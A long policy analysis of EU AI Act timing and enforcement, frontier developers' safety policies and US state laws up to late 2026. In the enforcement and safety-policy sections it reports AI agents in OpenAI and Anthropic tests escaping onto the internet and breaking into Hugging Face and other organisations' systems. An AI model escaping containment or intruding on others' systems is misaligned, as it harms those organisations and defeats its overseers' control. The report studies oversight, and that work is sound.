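Anyone who sells a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and let humans oversee it. European standards bodies write harmonised standards for these duties at the Commission's request, and the law presumes that a company following such a standard meets the duty it covers. Companies were expecting to use these standards to show compliance, but the standards were late.

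In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have replaced the fixed date with a condition. According to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the duties would start six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards or guidance existed, or a year after for AI built into products. The proposal also set a latest start date in case the standards never came, which Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

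The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the condition and kept only the final dates. The Commission therefore lost its power to bring the duties into effect, and their start no longer depends on how quickly the standards are finished. Companies also got the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready much sooner.

The institutions reached a deal in early May 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

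The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the missing standards and to national governments' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. Governments were supposed to have done this by 2 August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their central contact point by March 2026, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So most governments were late with an early duty of their own, and the Council, where those governments vote, then cited the lateness as a reason to postpone a duty on companies.

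### Systems already on the market

The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment keeps this exemption and specifies that a company that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

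Moving the deadline therefore postponed the duties and also exempted some systems from them. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 will be exempt, although the original timetable would have required it to comply from its first day. As with any limit that exempts existing capacity, companies have a reason to launch before the new deadline.

It is unclear how much this exemption will matter. A significant revision ends it, and developers revise software far more often than manufacturers redesign lifts or boilers. But the company that revises a system will be the first to decide whether the revision is significant.

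### The bans of February 2025

The early bans probably changed little, though their effects varied by practice. Social scoring of citizens was mostly something legislators feared would spread to Europe. Scraping photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases was an existing business, but privacy regulators in several member states had already fined the American company Clearview AI for it under older law. The ban on software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils is more likely to have changed what companies do, because vendors were selling such products before 2025. Proof would require evidence that a company withdrew a product from Europe because of the ban.

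Enforcement began too late to help much in judging whether the Act's early obligations bind. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act in August 2026, eighteen months after the bans took effect.

The newest ban is likely to require more than the 2025 bans did, because there is much clearer evidence that someone was already doing what it forbids. It covers AI systems built to make sexualised pictures of real people, and general tools if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under a different law, after people used its AI tool Grok to make such pictures. The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so there are no results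 yet.

The EU has since weakened one of the duties from February 2025. Companies originally had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Under the amended text, they must "take measures to support" that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The European Parliament and Council explained that the stricter duty was a burden, especially on smaller companies.

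### What developers published about their training data

The duties for general-purpose models allow a better test, because one of them produces a public document. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They use a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

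Without this duty, the largest developers would probably have published only a paragraph or two about their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both came with very brief descriptions of training data, much like those for earlier models. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave general descriptions of their data in response to California's training data law.

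In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched company websites, model repositories and technical reports for public summaries of training content (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller or more open developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria. A fifth document, from Microsoft, resembled the template but did not claim to fulfil the duty.

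The researchers scored all five against 242 criteria. The Swiss summary received 93 per cent for transparency and Microsoft's document 33 per cent. In response to the template's question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

The number then rose, and by about mid-July seven developers had used the template for eleven models, according to Maynard, who built a dataset of the summaries. The seven included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. When the Commission's power to issue fines began on 2 August, the AI Accountability Lab, which had run the January search, assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The summaries it assessed included Anthropic's and Mistral's. The researchers had trouble finding several of the summaries,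 even though the law requires developers to publish them in the same context as the model. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act.

Many developers seem to have treated the date when fines begin as the real deadline. Difficulty may explain some of the delay, since the AI Office published its template only nine days before the duty began, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what it required. But difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the delay, because the Swiss AI Initiative and SpeakLeash had complied by then with far fewer lawyers.

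This duty seems to have depth, though only a modest amount. Large developers now publish documents that they didn't publish before and did not volunteer under the Californian law. But the template uses broad size ranges instead of exact amounts, which limits how much even a complete summary can reveal. Maynard also found that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources in its summary.

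### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used in training, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, test and secure their models, and report serious incidents. Because the Act describes these duties only in general terms, the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies must show how they comply, either by signing the Code and using it or in some other way.

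According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signing the Code did not predict which companies published summaries. Meta had published one by mid-July, while Anthropic and Mistral, which had signed the whole Code, apparently had not. This makes some sense, because the Act requires companies to publish whether or not they signed. The Code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, since following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

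The safety chapter is harder to judge because much of the evidence is confidential. Several signatories already had safety policies and had used outside testers, so some of what they send to the AI Office is probably existing work relabelled. Reporting incidents to a European regulator was a newer duty, and it was soon put to a difficult test.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that the companies had filed incident reports. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the Commission lacked an overall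 picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A duty to report cannot fix that unless companies also monitor their agents better.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties for general-purpose models were law, but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict a model's availability in the EU and issue fines. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Commission's earlier supervision as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents model developers, so it could see this.

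The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

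On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, asking how many there had been, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had still only sent requests for information.

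The Act may not clearly cover the agents' escape, because it happened during testing and the Act exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, the safety duties have a large gap, because some of the most dangerous behaviour may occur before a model reaches any customer.

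The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. That is far more than it costs to publish a training summary, so the fine should be enough to make companies publish one if they believe the threat. It may not be enough to make a company hold back its best model for several months while competitors release theirs. The EU also has the power to keep a model off its market, which could cost a company more than the fine, but doing so would deprive European customers of the model and probably provoke the US government.

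In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, with support from researchers, point out that the most demanding duties depend largely on what developers say about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, including those about computing power and test results.

### Was the delay a repair or a retreat?

Defenders of the amendment can point out that it left most of the high-risk duties in place. Without it, companies would have faced legal duties in August 2026 with no standards to follow and, in many countries, no working regulator. The amendment also added a ban and gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems built on a developer's own models, including the power to inspect premises and seal records. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) argues that it would be a mistake to read the amendment as a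 broad pause. The Commission is still preparing for the new date and has published a draft form for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, with comments due by January 2027.

The strongest evidence for this reading is that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The Commission had a template and a Code ready for them, and enforcement began on the planned day despite President Trump's attacks on EU technology rules.

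Critics can point to political motives for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay of up to sixteen months. The amendment is also part of a series of ten packages meant to simplify EU law in areas from farming to defence, so missing standards were not the only motive.

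Some of the changes have little to do with missing standards. Legislators weakened the duty on staff training and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether some AI in products counts as high-risk. They also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Protection for machinery may not fall if the Commission does this faithfully, but it is another later stage that has yet to be completed.

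On balance, it seems that the delay responded to a real problem and that companies also used the problem to win concessions. The missing standards explain why the date moved, but not why some duties shrank. A second postponement would be much stronger evidence of a retreat. Under the amendment, the Commission should have standards or other guidance ready in time, but there is no provision for what happens if they are late again.

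Exporting countries could retaliate if importers kept their textile quotas past the final date. The AI Act's high-risk duties are meant to protect people such as job applicants and borrowers, who have no similar power. The legislators who set the date could also move it, and nobody could demand anything in return. Because the date was fixed, they at least had to move it through a published proposal and a recorded vote.

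Colorado also postponed a similar law, but left its duties unsettled. Its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when using AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but Polis had asked for changes when he signed it. In a special session in August 2025, legislators could not agree on changes to the duties and moved only the date, to 30 June 2026, which gave them another regular session to rewrite the law. Companies in Colorado therefore had reason to doubt both what the duties would be and when they would start. The EU changed its dates and duties together, so companies there at least have a settled text to prepare for.

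### Firms that prepared early

From November 2025 until July 2026, companies could not be sure which deadline applied, because the high-risk duties would still have started in August 2026 if negotiations had overrun. CADE warned at the time that the Commission's proposal left businesses with "more uncertainty than clarity". Companies that counted on a delay saved the money that cautious ones had to keep spending on preparation almost until July.

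Suppose that preparing a hiring tool costs €1 million, and that keeping records and repeating tests costs another €200,000 a year. A company that was ready in August 2026 has already spent the €1 million and, if it keeps up the work, will spend about €267,000 more before the duties begin. Its competitor can postpone all of this spending for sixteen months. If the competitor launches its tool in November 2027 and never changes it significantly, the exemption for existing systems lets it avoid the duties altogether. In this example, the exemption is worth much more to the competitor than the delay.

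Early preparation still has some value. Customers may prefer a tool with good documentation, and a company that wants to improve its product after 2027 will need to comply anyway. But the company may have to redo part of the work once the standards appear. These are inferences from the rules, since companies rarely publish what they spend on complying with a single law.

Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline have learned that they would have saved money by waiting. If many of them prepare less for the December 2027 deadline, legislators will again hear accurate reports that industry isn't ready.

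Companies could draw a similar lesson from the training summaries. Researchers publicly graded the summaries of the few developers that had published by January 2026, and the Swiss team agreed to correct the faults the researchers found. Larger companies published months later. More than 30 companies that had published nothing by late August received a letter asking them to explain why.

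## Company safety policies that promise to act when a model becomes dangerous

Several developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice already had their own safety policies. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months, and more companies pledged to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

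These policies consist mainly of if-then commitments. A company promises to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and, if a model has one, to add stricter safeguards or stop. The level of ability that triggers this later duty is called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic has to block that kind of help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

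The early duty is to test the model, which costs far less than securing it against spies or leaving it unreleased. The company must take those more expensive steps only if a condition is met, and the company that would pay for them also judges whether it is met.

Anthropic chose this design in 2023, when its models could do little except chat, because it wanted rules for dangers that didn't exist yet. It hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. It also expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

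### What changed before the first threshold

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 safeguards applied to the models of the time, and stricter ASL-3 safeguards applied to more dangerous models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The policy's central promise, quoted in PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required.

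The first rewrite, in October 2024, kept that promise but loosened several duties around it. Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

- Anthropic would run its full set of tests every six months instead of every three, because the shorter deadline had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.
- It gave up a fixed sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the threshold, because nobody could yet predict such margins reliably.
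- A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger ASL-3 automatically. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards.
- It dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers.

The same rewrite added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic (2026) also lists how the company fell short in the first year. Its latest tests were three days late, some left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. These failures were small and self-reported, but in two of the cases Anthropic then relaxed the rule it had not met.

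In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. But the promise would have forced Anthropic to define the ASL-4 tests before it needed them.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The only insiders the standard had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may be right, but Anthropic made the change only eight days before it activated the standard.

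### The stricter protections of May 2025

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, although it had not established that the model could.

The declaration required two kinds of protection. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. It also used access controls, monitoring and rewards for outsiders who found ways around these protections. To prevent theft, it had to restrict and record access to the model's weights and check the software on its computers, among other measures.

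This is probably the best example of an if-then commitment changing what a company did. Anthropic published its plans for the classifiers in October 2024, seven months before it needed them, and it says the policy made the work happen. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't observe what it would have done without the policy. It might have built some of these protections anyway, since it would suffer badly if its product helped with a biological attack. Many of the security measures in its 2024 plan were already in place, so the policy probably changed its work on classifiers more than its work on security.

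Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, which helps explain its caution. If a test result is unclear, a company can add affordable safeguards and proceed. It has more reason to wait for proof of danger if the safeguards would delay its best model for a year.

The protections also had a gap that neither Anthropic nor the public knew about for most of a year. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had had the gap for eleven months, and it raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

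### The promise to pause

Anthropic's policy in early 2026 set another threshold at the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to write a detailed case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling out this level of ability was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised a few months earlier.

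Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped this commitment. It kept the ASL-3 protections and divided everything beyond them into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

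The difference between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for security. If a model could help an expert team create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers defend their models at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers about the danger.

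Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible".

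Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it attributed the policy change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The new policy did add duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In July it promised to disclose whenever it removed material from the public version of a report. The same revision narrowed internal access to the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees.

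### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold that Anthropic declared met in November 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July version of the policy, it can be met in two ways. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier rate, if automated research is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

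Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic changed this definition twice in five months. In April it clarified that the definition referred to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it by the same amount. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

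Anthropic made the declaration in the documents for its share offering, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold.

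Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration may have appeared first in the prospectus because investors can sue a company over a misleading one.

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold, but most of it was already under way:

| Plan at the threshold | Status before November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research into protecting models from the strongest attackers | A goal since February; projects launched by April |
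| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats and suspicious behaviour | A goal since February |
| Systematic checks of how Claude behaves, including tests of the checking methods | A related goal since February |
| Internal testers who find more ways around safeguards than outside bounty hunters do | A goal since February |
| Risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer | Reports since February; the evaluator METR had reviewed sections of two |

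Anthropic notes in the policy that this list does not indicate "any separate or additional plans", so the declaration seems to have required very little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. It did not require a pause. The 2025 policy would have required much more. It called for at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic had promised not to continue without the required safeguards.

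Even the requirement for an outside review is uncertain. A separate clause requires one if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming such a model, so it could argue that the clause does not apply yet.

In Anthropic's favour, it acted on a forecast rather than waiting for proof. Measured progress lags behind the research that produces it, so a company that waits for the data may act too late. But a company can more easily declare a threshold met when doing so places little burden on it, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its declaration.

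### METR's assessment

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff, and METR published two reports on 5 November 2026. The main estimate in the first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

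Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies develop AI faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

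The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dealt with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company wrote that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

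Anthropic's wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR's plausible range was so wide that a gap of 0.03 means almost nothing, and a reader of the public report could not have known how close the figure was to 2. Opinions also differed inside METR. Most of the relevant researchers there and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July, while METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading the November assessment, thought it had been crossed by then.

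METR (2026) had also criticised the February risk report for not adequately supporting its findings on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

These reviews are the best evidence that the 2026 policy has some effect. It requires Anthropic to publish an argument about risk, and METR, an outside reviewer, has now found fault with that argument twice. But METR can only publish its opinion and needs Anthropic's consent to see the data, whereas the European Commission could use the carbon market's first measurements to lower the limit on emissions.

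### OpenAI's framework and the Critical rating

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework rates models by the harm they could enable in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and its highest rating is Critical. In the original version, OpenAI promised not to develop a model further if it was still rated Critical after safeguards.

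OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. A model rated High needed adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical also needed them during development. Under the new text, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI therefore still promised to stop, but the promise would lapse once the company had written a standard and judged that its safeguards met it.

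GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test this kind of promise. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for the model, and it restricted access. On 3 September it released Astra and confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra, if given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, with little human guidance.

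Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring among the new protections. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and planned to extend it to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity and slow or stop customers' tasks, including some unrelated to security.

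A company doesn't normally choose to interrupt paying customers, so these protections were probably substantial. But some of them may not have come from the framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave the company strong reasons to tighten its controls even without a written policy.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise about development. It never had to halt if it had specified Critical safeguards before Astra came close to the threshold, but if it was still working them out in August, it should have stopped improving the model until it finished. Settling this would take a record of when OpenAI specified the safeguards and what training it did in the meantime. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical and released that model too, so the rating now seems to lead to special operating conditions instead of a stop.

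### What happens if rivals do less

Both companies can do less on safety if their competitors do less. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly admit that it is making the change, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

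The last condition would still let OpenAI make its safeguards much weaker. If they rate 10 on some scale and a careless rival's rate 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this.

Anthropic has widened the exception to its safety restrictions. In 2023 it said it could imagine loosening them in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly heading towards disaster. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) extended the exception to cases where any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic made continuing development the default, and it now promises to delay development in only two situations.

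Anthropic's policy would constrain it in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it would have to match them before going on. The first situation is unlikely when several companies are close together, and the second cannot arise if even one competitor with such a model has failed to contain the risk.

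A conditional promise can still be useful. If each company will hold back only when the others do, each has a reason to show the others that it is holding back. Rivals have nothing to gain by joining a company that has promised to hold back regardless of what they do. But conditional promises work this way only if companies can see one another's safeguards. METR needed special access to judge how fast Anthropic was moving, and Anthropic has no such access to OpenAI.

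### California and New York

Two US states have turned parts of these policies into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP (a measure of total computation) and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

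SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to ignore a promise in its framework while the promise stands, but the company can withdraw the promise by rewriting the framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the strictest rules cover.

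The law may not require companies to keep their most ambitious promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that the policy is voluntary. If a company puts its modest promises in the framework the law requires and its ambitious ones elsewhere, the duty to follow the framework covers only the modest ones. The ban on misleading statements probably still applies to both.

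Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. A repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which was the only part that could have stopped a release regardless of the company's own policy.

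### Learning or escape

The defence of rewriting these policies is that companies wrote them before they understood the problem. A developer that kept a bad test only because it had promised to would waste effort and might miss the real danger. Williams and Freund accept a version of this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

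Critics answer that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, so a company that withdraws the promise then was never bound by it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

One way to tell the two apart is to look at the reason for each change. The insider exclusion of May 2025 rested on an argument about how harm would occur, which an expert could check. The February 2026 rewrite rested partly on Anthropic's discovery that its tests gave ambiguous answers. It also rested on competition, but Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that the higher safeguards might be too hard for one company. It later learned that governments would not solve the problem in time. That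 is new information of a kind, though it affects the burden of keeping the promise rather than the danger the promise addressed.

Companies that are learning should sometimes discover that a rule is too weak and tighten it just before it starts to constrain them. Anthropic has added reporting duties and outside review, and its May 2026 revision partly widened one biological threshold to include weapons as destructive as COVID-19, not only far worse ones. But every change it has made to the duty to stop has weakened that duty.

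The strongest evidence that these policies bind would be a policy forcing a company to hold back a model it wanted to use. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra come close, but they lasted only weeks before the release. Anthropic's delayed training run is another candidate, but its current policy allows it to pause whenever it likes, so the policy may not have caused the delay.

On this evidence, the commitments seem to have bound the companies while the safeguards were affordable, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as more expensive safeguards drew near. The next revision may test this further. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models. Now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met, it could add a condition under which it must stop, or it could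 move the threshold again.

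## Pledges to governments from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

A company can rewrite its own safety policy at any time, but a promise to a government might be harder to drop because officials can ask about it later. AI companies have made three main rounds of these promises: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None is legally enforceable.

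### The 2023 commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they expected from the start that law would follow as a later stage.

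The first version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else on the market at the time. A company whose models never passed that level could sign without taking on any obligations. The September version instead used each company's own best model as the threshold.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately answered every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Random answers with about the same share of yeses as the final scores would have matched half the time, so the scores involve a good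 deal of judgement.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst, with 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

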